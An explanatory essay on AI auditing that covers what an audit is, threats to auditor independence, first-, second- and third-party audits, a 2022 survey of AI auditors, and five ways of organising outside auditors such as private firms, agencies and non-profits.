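# Who audits AI: first-, second- and third-party audits and five kinds of outside auditor

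## What an audit is and what makes an auditor independent

An audit checks a system or an organisation against stated criteria and ends in a report to someone who relies on the result. The word comes from the Latin *auditus*, a hearing, because Roman officials examined accounts that people gave aloud. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, traces the modern practice to 1844, when the British Parliament began to require company directors to issue audited financial statements to investors. Shareholders in large industrial companies had left professional managers to run the business and wanted a way to hold them to account. Safety audits also go back to nineteenth-century Britain, where workers in dangerous factories formed unions and pressed for better conditions. Audits of AI are recent and borrow from both traditions.

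### Audit, evaluation, certification and assurance

*Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process in which the auditor gathers objective evidence and judges how far it meets the audit criteria. Those criteria can come from a law, a contract, an industry standard or the organisation's own policies. *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission, adds that someone must define the requirements before the audit starts, so that the auditor knows what information to collect. An auditor cannot check whether an AI model is "safe", for example, until someone has defined the term. But if a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) has promised to test every new model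 for its usefulness in cyberattacks before release, an auditor can check whether it did.

Evaluation is a broader term than audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses it for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or the organisation that runs it. The paper reserves "verification" for confirming a specific claim, such as how much computing power a company used in training. An audit may include both. If a laboratory finds that a model completes 30 percent of a set of hacking tasks, it has done an evaluation. An auditor could compare that figure with the limit in the developer's policy, check that the developer ran the tests it says it ran, and report whether the developer kept to the policy.

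An audit may be followed by certification, which in ISO/IEC's terms is a third party's formal statement that an organisation, product or system has met the requirements. When a company makes this statement about itself, ISO/IEC call it a declaration. Accreditation is a recognised body's formal statement that an auditor is competent and impartial. An audit can end without a certificate, because the auditee may fail. A certificate gives no legal guarantee by itself, and the body that issued it can suspend or withdraw it. Withdrawal matters for AI because, as Brundage and colleagues warn, an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes the model or the software around it, or as people start using it differently. They want findings to lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

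Assurance is the confidence that a reader can reasonably take from this work. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA 2024) describes an assurance engagement as one in which an accountant gathers enough evidence to express a conclusion that raises the confidence of "intended users other than the responsible party". Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for frontier AI. At the lower levels the auditor takes much of the company's information on trust, while at the highest the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. They place the best practice of January 2026 at the first level and consider the top two not yet feasible. Two reports called "audits" can therefore justify very different amounts of confidence. Financial auditing has long had a related problem, the "expectations gap" between what the public thinks an audit guarantees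 (no fraud, for example) and the narrower job that auditors take on.

Social scientists use "audit" in another sense. Their "audit study" is a field experiment, often meant to expose discrimination. In a well-known 2004 case that Mökander cites, researchers answered job advertisements with similar invented résumés under white-sounding or black-sounding names, and those with white-sounding names were 50 percent more likely to get a callback. Researchers have since run similar tests on AI systems and found, for instance, that systems for classifying faces by gender were markedly more accurate on lighter-skinned men than on darker-skinned women. Such studies tend to be adversarial, whereas a professional firm that audits a client aims, in Mökander's account, to produce comfort. Partly because usage is so loose, the Center for Democracy and Technology's September 2026 article *Getting Third-Party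 AI Assessment Right* groups all outside assessing, evaluating, auditing and verifying under "third-party AI assessment".

### The auditor, the auditee and the user of the report

Every audit involves three roles. The auditor examines the system or conduct of an organisation, which is called the auditee. The user of the report relies on it to make a decision, and might be a hospital choosing software, an insurer setting a premium or a regulator deciding whether to intervene.

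A case from 2025 shows why the user needs the auditor. Workado sold an "AI Content Detector" to people who wanted to know whether a human or an AI had written a text, and advertised it as 98 percent accurate. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, alleged that independent testing found it only 53 percent accurate on general-purpose text, barely better than tossing a coin. According to the FTC, Workado had said that it developed the tool on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the underlying model could effectively classify only academic writing.

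A customer could hardly have found this out alone. She would have needed a large collection of texts whose authorship she already knew, and the time and skill to run a fair test on them. Workado could run that test but had a commercial reason to want a high number. The outside testers had less at stake and could use Workado's own claim of 98 percent as the criterion. Their result came too late for people who had already paid. The FTC's final order bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes them.

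Outsiders could at least test the detector by feeding it text. They cannot see much of what matters about a frontier developer, such as how it trained a model, which tests it ran and dropped, and how well it guards its systems against theft. Brundage and colleagues accept that companies have good reasons to keep some of these details confidential, and add that many would mean little to a reader without expert help. Publishing more is therefore only a partial remedy. Users also cannot simply take the developer's word, because the people who judge whether a model is safe enough work for a company that wants to release it, and may come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early. An auditor can examine the confidential material and publish a conclusion while keeping the material confidential.

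ISO also names an "audit client", the person or organisation that requests the audit. The client may be a regulator, a customer or the auditee itself. When the auditee is the client, the developer ordering the report would like it to be favourable, but the hospital or insurer relying on it needs it to be accurate. Most doubts about hired auditors stem from this difference in interests.

### What an auditor can examine

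Often one company trains a large general-purpose model and other companies adapt it for particular jobs. *Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) therefore distinguishes audits at three layers. A governance audit examines the company that designs and distributes the model. A model audit examines the model itself, after its initial training and before its release. An application audit examines a product built on the model.

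A recruitment agency might use a language model to rank job applicants. A governance auditor would ask the model's developer who can delay a release, whether the company followed its own safety policy, and how it handles reports of harm. A model auditor would test the model itself, for instance to see whether it repeats stereotypes or leaks personal data from its training text. An application auditor would study the ranking tool in use and check whether it ranks women below equally qualified men.

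None of these audits can replace the others. A model's risks depend heavily on its use, so a model auditor cannot foresee everything a recruitment agency might do with it, and the agency's auditor is unlikely to discover how the developer trained the model. Mökander and colleagues therefore want the findings at each layer to inform the audits at the others. If the model auditor finds that the model scores identical applications differently under different names, the application auditor knows to check for that problem. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the frontier system it builds on. They warn against "abstraction errors", in which people examine one component and draw conclusions about the whole. A developer can do harm even with a model it never sells, for example by failing to stop thieves from copying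 it.

The three layers specify what to audit but not who should do it. The auditor could be a private firm, a government agency, an industry body, a non-profit or an international organisation. A finding from any of them is of little use to an outsider who suspects that the auditor had reasons to please the auditee.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

In everyday speech, an independent auditor is one who does not work for the auditee. ISO/IEC distinguish "independence", which is freedom from another party's control, from "impartiality", which is objectivity about the outcome. A university researcher whom no developer controls may still lack impartiality because they own shares in the company they are auditing or have spent years telling journalists that it is reckless.

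Accountants put both ideas under independence but divide it differently, into independence in fact and independence in appearance. Independence in fact, which IESBA calls independence of mind, is a state of mind in which nothing improper sways the auditor's judgement. Independence in appearance means having no ties so significant that a reasonable and informed outsider would probably conclude that something improper had swayed that judgement. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, explains that appearance matters because people can generally judge a state of mind only from external facts. The SEC therefore considers what a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant circumstances would conclude.

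An auditor's actual independence can differ from how independent she appears. An auditor who owns shares in a developer might report honestly against her own interest, while another with no visible tie might go easy on the developer because he hopes to work there. A rule based on appearances would exclude the honest shareholder but not the auditor who wants a job. That is a real drawback, but it is hard to see what else a user of the audit could go by. Appearances also matter because a large part of an audit's purpose is to give people confidence in its findings. The SEC pointed out in a 2020 rule that investors have less confidence in an audit if they do not perceive the auditor as independent, however honest the auditor is.

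The word "reasonable" means that an auditor does not fail the test just because the most suspicious critic objects. In IESBA's version, the imagined outsider need not be an accountant but must understand the subject well enough to weigh the facts impartially. A real outsider can apply the test only if the auditor discloses those facts, such as whether the developer paid for the audit or used to employ the lead auditor.

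Independence does not make an auditor competent, and it can limit the auditor's access. According to Brundage and colleagues, a company's own staff usually see a great deal but have a conflict of interest, while outsiders without that conflict often see too little to judge the risk. Giving outsiders more access helps, but it also creates new ties to the company.

### Five threats to independence

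The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) sorts the pressures on an auditor's judgement into five types of threat in its code of ethics. The board wrote the code for accountants, so it doesn't bind a company that tests AI models and employs no accountants, but the five types still apply fairly well to AI audits.

A self-interest threat exists when a financial or other interest could improperly influence the auditor. Owning shares in the client is the obvious example, but fear of losing a longstanding client also counts. If a small testing firm earns two-thirds of its income from one frontier developer, its staff know, without the developer mentioning it, that some of them could lose their jobs over a damning report.

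Self-review arises when auditors judge work that they or their colleagues did earlier. One of IESBA's examples is an accountant who installs a client's financial systems and then reports on how well they operate. Similarly, an AI consultancy might build a filter to stop a chatbot from giving instructions for making weapons, and later audit that filter. If the filter failed, the consultancy would have to report its own bad work. Having different employees do the audit helps somewhat, but the firm's reputation is still at stake.

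An auditor who promotes the client's position too far creates an advocacy threat. IESBA's examples include lobbying for legislation on a client's behalf and taking the client's side in a legal dispute. Suppose an audit firm, lobbying for a developer, tells a legislature that the developer's safeguards make a proposed law unnecessary. If the firm later examines those safeguards and finds them weak, it has to contradict its own testimony.

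Familiarity undermines independence more slowly, as a long or close relationship leads the auditor to sympathise with the client or accept its work too readily. This is a problem for embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with continuing access to a developer's staff, systems and documents. After two years in the same meetings, an evaluator may understand the company far better than a newcomer could, but may also have stopped asking the questions a newcomer would ask. IESBA suggests moving people off the team after a time or having someone outside the team review their work. Brundage and colleagues call for cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, in either direction.

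Intimidation is actual or perceived pressure that deters an auditor from acting objectively. For example, a developer might hint that it will deny the auditor early access to its next model unless the auditor removes a paragraph from the report. IESBA also lists a subtler form, in which the auditor feels pressured to agree with the client because the client has more expertise. This form seems especially relevant to AI, because the engineers who built a model usually know more about it than any outside auditor. If they say the auditor has misunderstood how the model works, they may be right, or they may just want the finding dropped.

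One arrangement can create several threats. For example, a developer that supplies most of a firm's income is also well placed to intimidate it. A threat does not prove bias, and IESBA does not disqualify an auditor for every tie. The auditor must identify the threat and judge how serious it is. It must then remove the cause, turn the job down, or reduce the threat with safeguards, such as an outside reviewer or a second firm that repeats part of the work. The weakness of this approach is that auditors judge their own independence.

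### Four questions about any audit

An outsider can rarely observe any of this directly. Four facts about the arrangement are easier to find out, and they help show which threats are likely.

An auditor's independence depends partly on who chooses it. A developer that can pick from several firms may pick the most lenient, and the firms know this. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement partly to stop companies from shopping around in this way.

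Payment is the most obvious source of self-interest for an auditor. The auditee can pay without choosing the auditor, since a regulator could select the auditor and send the auditee the bill.

An auditor's independence depends partly on who governs it. This includes the people who own it, sit on its board or can dismiss its director, and any outside body that sets its standards and inspects its work. A non-profit organisation may refuse all money from AI companies and still have those companies' employees on its board.

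Brundage and colleagues would send the full report to the developer's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, and give the public a summary or a redacted version. What readers learn then depends largely on who has editorial control, the right to decide what the report says and which parts are removed. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people. An audit that only the developer's executives may read can still help them fix a fault, but it gives a hospital or an insurer nothing to rely on.

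## First-, second- and third-party audits

ISO sorts audits into three types by how closely the auditor is tied to the organisation being audited. In a first-party audit, an organisation audits itself or has someone do so on its behalf. In a second-party audit, a customer or another party with an interest in the organisation audits it or sends someone to do so. Independent auditing organisations, including certification bodies and government agencies, carry out third-party audits. But many AI researchers use these labels differently, and the main disagreement is over the very common arrangement in which a company hires an outside firm to audit it.

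### First-party audits

A company's own staff can usually see far more than an outsider. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, point out that outside auditors can often examine only a model's outputs, because companies protect their training data and unfinished models as trade secrets. Internal auditors can examine both, and they can start before launch, when the company can still change the product or drop it. In 2018 the press reported that Amazon had abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, treat this as an exception, because companies seldom publish what their internal auditors find.

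"Internal audit" can loosely mean any audit by insiders, including the tests that engineers run on their own model. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, uses the term in its stricter corporate sense, for a team that checks whether the company's risk management works and reports directly to the board of directors. The team's role comes from the three lines model, a scheme from the Institute of Internal Auditors that most listed companies use. The first line is the operating teams, which make the product and are responsible for managing its risks. The second line is the risk functions, such as compliance and security teams, which advise the operating teams and challenge their decisions. The third line is internal audit, which stays out of the other two jobs so that it can judge how well people do them.

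At a frontier developer, engineers might test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon and report that the risk is low. A risk team might question their choice of tests and accept the result. An internal auditor would ask whether those tests could have detected a high risk, and would report the answer to the board. Non-executive directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, who may tell them what they want to hear. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and some members reportedly felt he had withheld important information. Schuett admits that it is hard to know whether an internal audit team would have changed anything.

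He gives several reasons to doubt a developer's own tests. The developer may not have tested for some capabilities, lab results may not hold in real use, and people who want to release a model may play down worrying results. An internal auditor could sit in on the meetings where staff discuss the results. She could also check whether the company keeps a promise to pause development when its safeguards are inadequate. A pause would cost so much that everyone involved has a reason to find the safeguards adequate. Because she does not answer to management, employees could bring their concerns to her.

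Schuett found no public sign that frontier developers had an internal audit team. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (December 2025), Gomez, Buick and colleagues still found little evidence that anyone was checking developers' governance and controls as a whole, although outsiders were testing particular models. They favour a mixed team, with a chief auditor on the company's staff and specialists from outside. Even a fully outsourced team would be first-party in ISO's terms if it worked on the company's behalf. Timing is also difficult. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, which means about three releases between annual audits. Findings about a model's behaviour go out of date fastest. Arrangements such as who can stop a release change more slowly and cost less to audit.

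Raji, Smart and colleagues describe how an internal team could audit a single product before launch. The five stages of their procedure are scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection (SMACTR). They illustrate it with an imaginary consultancy with five AI principles and two clients. One wants a tool to screen for child abuse, and the other wants a photo booth that takes the picture when people smile.

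In the scoping stage, the auditors read the product's requirements and write an ethical review and a social impact assessment, but hardly touch the system itself. In the mapping stage, they find out who built which part, interview the engineers and begin a "failure modes and effects analysis", a safety engineering method for listing the ways a design could fail. A false alarm from the abuse tool could separate a family, and a missed case could result in a child's death. The seemingly harmless photo booth could fail people with autism, or people from cultures where smiling for a photograph is less usual.

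The auditors then collect the project's documents. For the smile detector, these include a datasheet (a standard description of the training data) showing that about 78 percent of the faces belong to people aged 45 or under. That would be a good reason to test the detector on older faces. After testing, the auditors compare the results with the company's principles, and their report can lead the company to drop the product.

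One drawback is that the company wrote the principles, and Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic auditing*, question whether such an audit can discover if a system is really ethical. Another drawback is that documents are often missing, and Raji, Smart and colleagues allow the auditors to write some of them. An auditor who does so may be judging her own work, which is the self-review threat in IESBA's code. Still, the procedure leaves documents that an outside auditor can use later.

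The more serious problem is usually that managers can ignore or silence their own auditors. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) write in *Outsider Oversight* that Google dismissed researchers on its AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, which later became essential to its plans. They also cite reports that Facebook suppressed its researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. Some audits never begin. The researcher Meredith Whittaker told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that company lawyers would not allow internal audits, because limiting liability meant "maintaining plausible deniability around harm".

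Outsiders tend to learn of such failures from leaks and press reports. A lack of published findings from a company's internal auditors is not evidence that they found no problems. A board can notice the trouble earlier from warning signs such as a chief auditor who reports to an executive whose work she audits, or a finding that recurs year after year.

### Second-party audits

Raji, Xu and colleagues describe second-party audits as those done by one party to a contract, or by someone that party hires, usually to check that the other party has kept to the contract. A buyer can also make an audit a condition of the sale. Their AI example is public procurement, where an agency that buys an AI product may need to audit it for bias. Some legislative proposals on facial recognition have included such audits.

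Suppose a city wants to use facial recognition to find missing people. It can write a maximum error rate for each racial group into the contract, insist on testing the system with pictures from its own cameras, and withhold payment if the system fails. The city then has clear criteria, a realistic test and, unlike many auditors, a way to act on a bad result. But it can see only what the contract entitles it to see, and if the vendor built the product on another company's model, that company has no obligation to the city.

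Buyers have good reason to look for faults before they pay. In a survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, 86 percent of respondents thought that the vendor and the client were both responsible for bias in a purchased tool. The official who chose the system may also prefer not to find faults after the purchase.

A buyer's interests can also differ from those of the people on whom it uses the system. Raji, Xu and colleagues observe that companies selling policing tools put the needs of the police first, even though the people being policed may want something else. A police department that audits such a tool could also overlook those people's interests. It might check how quickly the tool produces leads but not how often it sends officers to the wrong address. Such failures come to light when people outside the contract complain of harms that its criteria did not cover. Earlier warning signs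 include a contract that gives the buyer no right to test the system, or an "audit" that consists of the vendor's answers to a questionnaire.

### Third-party audits

A third-party auditor neither made the system nor buys it. Raji, Xu and colleagues compared audits in other fields in the United States and found that third-party arrangements vary widely. Public agencies inspect nursing homes, for example, while private bodies check children's toys. All the audit systems they studied gave the auditor some way to see confidential information, such as a right to enter premises or read accounts. AI auditors often lack such access. A regulator may have the legal power to demand documents, but a hired firm sees what its contract allows, and a journalist may see only what any user can.

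Third-party audits matter most to people who have neither a contract with the company nor a reason to trust it. Benbouzid and colleagues note that a third-party audit costs more than an internal one but earns more trust, especially if it ends in a recognised certificate. Outsiders who work uninvited can also investigate questions that no client would pay them to examine. In 2016, ProPublica journalists analysed scores that a company called Northpointe sold to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. They found that the scores wrongly flagged black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white defendants. But Raji, Smart and colleagues point out that a product has often already harmed people by the time outsiders can test it.

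An outside auditor is not necessarily thorough. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, tested commercial facial recognition systems for years without measuring how well they worked for different groups. Raji, Xu and colleagues say it therefore failed to notice until 2019 that the systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. They also criticise the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, for largely accepting companies' own benchmarks when it assesses AI devices. Readers can often detect a problem like the FDA's by checking whose data the auditor used. An omission like NIST's is harder to detect, because every figure in the report may be correct, and it may take another outsider to notice what is missing.

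Much of what people call AI auditing involves no third party. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on auditing how AI components work together in larger systems, found that most of the audits lacked an external, independent auditor. More than half of the documents did not specify the auditor. About two-thirds of the audits were concepts or proposals, so the gap may partly reflect how new the field is.

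### The clash of definitions

ISO counts a certification body as a third party, even though the company seeking the certificate commonly chooses and pays it. ISO's definition does not mention payment. Legislators have used the term similarly. Illinois's 2026 law on frontier AI will require large developers to retain "a third party to perform an independent audit", according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

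Costanza-Chock and colleagues would call that auditor second-party, because they define second-party auditors as contractors and third-party auditors as having no contractual relationship with the auditee. The AI Now Institute, a research group, has adopted their classification. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, drop the term "second-party" and distinguish internal auditors from "external" auditors, whom the organisation hires, and "third-party" auditors, whom it does not hire.

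The table applies the three schemes to five cases.

| Case | ISO | Costanza-Chock and colleagues | Cen and Alur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's staff review its hiring algorithm | First-party | First-party | Internal |
| A city audits a facial recognition system it has bought | Second-party | No clear place | Third-party |
| The hiring company pymetrics funds academics to audit its software | Third-party, or first-party if they act on its behalf | Second-party | External |
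| The FDA reviews a medical AI tool | Third-party | Third-party | Third-party |
| ProPublica analyses Northpointe's scores uninvited | Third-party, if it counts as an audit | Third-party | Third-party |

The schemes agree about the company's own staff and the regulator but disagree about the city. Under Costanza-Chock and colleagues' scheme, the city cannot be a third party because it has a purchase contract with the vendor, but it is not the vendor's contractor either. Under Cen and Alur's, it must be a third party because the vendor did not hire it. In industry, "second-party audit" ordinarily means an audit by the buyer, and neither scheme has an obvious place for that. ProPublica is hard to classify for a different reason. Raji, Xu and colleagues say that people do not conventionally count work by journalists, academics and non-profits as auditing, however much it has exposed.

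The computer scientists Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, working as contractors, examined the code that pymetrics used to screen job candidates and tested it on deliberately biased data. They published their methods and results in full. But pymetrics had funded the study, and several of its employees were co-authors. When the company marketed the work as a peer-reviewed "third-party audit", many researchers in the field objected in an open letter. The label was perhaps defensible under ISO's definition, but it was wrong under that of Costanza-Chock and colleagues. Under either definition, a job applicant could not have learned from the label that employees were co-authors. Their role seems at least as worrying as the funding, because co-authors normally have a say in what a paper concludes.

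Writers even disagree about which auditors are "internal" and which are "external". METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has evaluated models for OpenAI and Anthropic. Schuett calls it an external auditor because it is not part of either company, though he notes that METR sees itself as a research organisation. He adds that Abeba Birhane and colleagues classify auditors by whether they have a contract with the company, which would make METR internal.

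A law requiring a "third-party audit" would let a developer choose and pay an audit firm under ISO's definition, but would forbid this under the other definition. Specialists do not always keep to their own definitions. Costanza-Chock and colleagues describe New York City's law on hiring tools as requiring third-party audits, while Cen and Alur list its auditor as external. Brundage and colleagues want frontier auditors to be "genuinely independent third parties". They also call for new payment models that would make auditors less dependent on auditees, so they apparently accept that an auditee can pay a third-party auditor.

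It is clearer to keep ISO's three types and use "hired auditor" for any third-party auditor that the auditee chooses and pays. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades independence by who controls the auditor. The lowest grade is self-review, followed by review by a second team under the same management, and then by a separate organisation that the auditee pays. Most third-party algorithmic audits today are of this last kind, according to the paper. The highest grade is for an auditor who is appointed and paid by someone other than the auditee and has enforceable rights of access.

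The same paper also considers whether an AI auditor runs on the same underlying model as the system it audits, a factor the older schemes leave out. If it does, the two are likely to miss the same faults. Suppose each misses 10 percent of faults. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 1 percent. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss 5.5 percent. An AI auditor from a separate company could therefore be formally independent and still catch few faults that the audited system misses.

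### The 2022 field scan of AI auditors

Costanza-Chock and colleagues also produced what they call the first comprehensive field scan of AI auditing. They listed 438 people at 189 organisations who audited AI or did closely related work, and interviewed leading figures in ten sessions of 45 to 60 minutes. They then ran an anonymous survey in September and October 2021, first by invitation and later through an open link. It drew 152 responses, 57 of them from the invited list. Only 56 respondents had worked on an audit. Twelve described themselves as first-party auditors, 16 as second-party and 11 as third-party. Respondents could choose more than one role.

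The percentages for each type of auditor are therefore based on a handful of people. Most respondents were in the United States, and the survey took place before the current generation of general-purpose models. The results are better evidence of what problems auditors face than of how common each problem is now.

In this survey, 58 percent of second-party auditors and 50 percent of third-party auditors reported lacking necessary access to data or to technical parts of the system. No first-party auditor did. Hired firms count as second-party auditors here, so the results suggest that a contract did not reliably give the auditor access. The 50 percent figure describes outsiders with no contract, so it isn't evidence about the hired firms that ISO calls third parties.

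Working inside the company had its own drawbacks. One internal audit lead at a social media company said that the safest place for the team was in risk and compliance, but also the worst, because everyone hated working with that department. Auditors of all types had little power to make auditees act on their findings. Eighty percent had recommended changes that the auditee did not make, and 65 percent said that auditees would not commit to fixing the problems the auditors found. Among all respondents, 89 percent agreed that companies do not act on ethical problems with AI unless they face public pressure.

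Some interviewees doubted that more auditing would mean more independent auditing. Liz O'Sullivan, who ran the audit firm Parity, feared that a legal requirement would attract "disingenuous businesses". Cathy O'Neil, who runs the audit firm ORCAA, worried that technically skilled but naive auditors could be "taken in" by companies that wanted a narrow audit. Still, 95 percent of respondents thought the law should require audits, at least for high-stakes systems. Formal accreditation of auditors was among their lowest priorities.

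Respondents favoured disclosure much more than they practised it. Eighty-two percent wanted the law to require it, although they split almost evenly over whether to release the full results and code or only the main measurements. When the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, only seven supplied any documentation and four linked to results. Half of the third-party auditors said they always disclosed their findings. Among first- and second-party auditors, 30 percent could do so at most half the time, and several respondents blamed confidentiality agreements with clients. Yet every auditor whom more than one respondent named as among the best in the field had published at least one audit.

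An auditor's good reputation may not be enough to change this. O'Neil's own firm, ORCAA, audited HireVue, another company that screens job candidates, by reviewing its documents and interviewing people inside and outside the company. HireVue then drew criticism for misrepresenting the results and for making readers sign a non-disclosure agreement to see the report. O'Neil told the researchers that she could not demand disclosure, because clients "simply won't hire me". Costanza-Chock and colleagues conclude that the law should require companies to disclose the main results and methods, so that no client can insist on complete secrecy.

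## Five kinds of outside auditor and how to choose among them

Cathy O'Neil could not insist on publishing her audits because her clients were free to hire someone else. An auditor with another source of income or a legal right to inspect would not have that problem, though it might have others. Mökander and colleagues list five ways to organise independent audits of large language models, each with a precedent in another field.

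### The five arrangements

The most familiar arrangement is a private firm that the developer chooses and pays, as companies do with the accounting firms that audit their books. A government agency could instead run audits centrally, with money from the state, the industry or both, as the FDA does when it approves food and drug substances. An industry body runs itself but relies on fees from its member companies. Mökander and colleagues compare it to the British Safety Council, which audits health and safety at work. A non-profit organisation also runs itself, but relies on public grants and donations, like the Rainforest Alliance, which audits forestry. An international organisation is funded and run by its member countries, like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which audits nuclear medicine, the use of radioactive substances to diagnose and treat patients.

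The table compares the five kinds of auditor on choice, payment, governance and editorial control. Mökander and colleagues identify the funding source for all five, but they say who chooses the auditor only for private firms and do not discuss who controls the report. The remaining entries on those two questions show what each arrangement would normally imply.

| Arrangement and precedent | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? | Who governs it? | Who controls the report? |
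|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private firm (accounting firms) | The auditee | The auditee | The firm's owners | Auditor and auditee, by contract |
| Government agency (FDA) | Legislators, by law | The state, the industry or both | The state | The agency, within the law |
| Industry body (British Safety Council) | Companies, by joining | Member companies, through fees | Its own board, which may include members | The body, under rules its members may influence |
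| Non-profit (Rainforest Alliance) | The non-profit itself, or the auditee if the work needs its permission | Public grants and donors | Its own board | The non-profit, unless an access agreement limits it |
| International organisation (IAEA) | Member countries, by agreement | Member countries | Member countries | The organisation, within limits its members set |

Mökander and colleagues weigh only private firms and agencies in detail. Private firms are under constant pressure to innovate, which helps when the models change quickly. But they also need good relations with developers to stay in business, which raises the risk of collusion. Some researchers have therefore called for an "FDA for algorithms" to approve high-risk systems before release. Such an agency could hold every developer to the same standard and would not depend on any of them for work, but it might delay releases and stifle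 innovation. Other countries might also reject a national agency's judgement. An international organisation could presumably avoid this last problem, though Mökander and colleagues do not discuss this.

They leave the choice open because different institutions are emerging in different countries and industries, and because any outside auditor could follow their procedure. But they advise like-minded developers to set up and fund an independent industry body that conducts or commissions audits. They warn that in the meantime outsiders will find it hard to verify claims that an AI system has been audited.

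### What the list leaves out

Each entry on the list pairs a source of funding with a form of control, but other pairings are possible. The list omits, for example, a private firm that a regulator selects and the developer pays. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) also treats funding as a separate matter, to be organised through a body that would provide accreditation and funding for AI assessment. The Federation says that claims about the safety of AI systems currently rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on vendors that the companies select.

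Many auditors combine features of more than one kind. METR is a non-profit, but the developers whose models it tests decide how much it may see. The European Union's "notified bodies" have official authority to assess high-risk products, and Mökander and colleagues mention them as a form of government involvement. Many of these bodies, however, are private companies that the manufacturer pays.

The list also leaves out access. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators of frontier AI in December 2025 could use a model only as an ordinary customer could. Participation was voluntary, and the evaluators depended on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. A non-profit funded by donations can still lose its access after a harsh report. A government agency with no legal power to inspect is in much the same position. Someone choosing an auditor should therefore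 ask what happens if the developer refuses access.

### The three-step logic

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, sort auditors mainly by who selects them. They distinguish a company's internal staff, auditors the company selects, auditors the state appoints, and public bodies that conduct audits themselves. An auditor that hopes to be reappointed by the state has a reason to do good work rather than please the company. Stein and colleagues add that many publicly appointed auditors currently have conflicts of interest, for instance because they also sell consulting.

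To find out when states audit directly, they compared nine regimes, eight in the United States and one in the European Union. They rated each industry low, medium or high on seven factors:

- how uncertain its risks are
- how badly they could harm outsiders
- how much the public cares about them
- how concentrated the market is
- how costly it is to verify a company's claims
- how sensitive the necessary information is
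- how rare the auditor's skills are

They also divided an audit into three stages: developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. The table gives each regime's average rating, from 1 (low) to 3 (high), and the role of public bodies.

| Regime | Average rating | Stages in which a public body takes part | Public audit staff | Staff if scaled to a $25 billion industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
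| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 2.66 | All three | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aircraft safety | 2.43 | All three | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Medical devices and software | 2.29 | All three | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Large online platforms (EU) | 2.00 | All three | 50 | Not given |
| Cybersecurity of defence contractors | 1.86 | Two | Not given | Not given |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | 1.86 | Developing the method | Under 30 | 250–400 |
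| Credit ratings of securities | 1.50 | Developing the method | 30 | Under 30 |
| Company accounts | 1.43 | Developing the method | Under 30 | Under 30 |
| Radio devices | 1.43 | Developing the method | Under 30 | Under 30 |

Public bodies do more where the ratings are high. In aviation, they take part in every stage. For radio devices, which come in a great many kinds, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies check the auditors.

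Stein and colleagues use this pattern to derive three steps for deciding who should audit. The first is to ask how critical the audit is. It is critical if the possible harm is severe or poorly understood, if checking the company's claims is expensive, or if the auditor must see sensitive information. A critical audit needs a public body or a state-appointed auditor. A company may choose its own auditor only where the risks are well understood and the tests are standardised.

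The second step is to ask who has, or could acquire, the staff, skills and access to do the work efficiently. A public body can examine a few nuclear plants but not every new radio device, so private firms are better suited to a large volume of routine audits. The third step is to choose the auditor based on these answers. A rare and dangerous test goes to an independent auditor, even a slow one, while a common and well-understood test goes to whoever can do it quickly and well.

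The evidence for these steps is suggestive at best. Stein and colleagues describe who audits in nine industries but do not measure whether the audits work. They assume that a regime is effective when its auditors suit its risks. This matters because aviation scores near the top for public involvement, yet Brundage and colleagues blame the Boeing 737 MAX disasters partly on regulators who let the manufacturer certify too much of its own work.

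Some of the ratings are also crude. Stein and colleagues measured public concern by counting Google News results, and potential harm by looking up each industry in the British government's National Risk Register. The register lists no accounting risk, so accounting rated low for harm, despite collapses such as Enron's. For advanced AI, they could give only a range, from 1.7 to 2.86. The low end would put AI between credit ratings and power grids, where private auditors do most of the auditing, while the high end would put it above every industry in the study. The ratings cannot settle who should audit AI as a whole, but the three steps are still useful as questions to ask about a particular audit.

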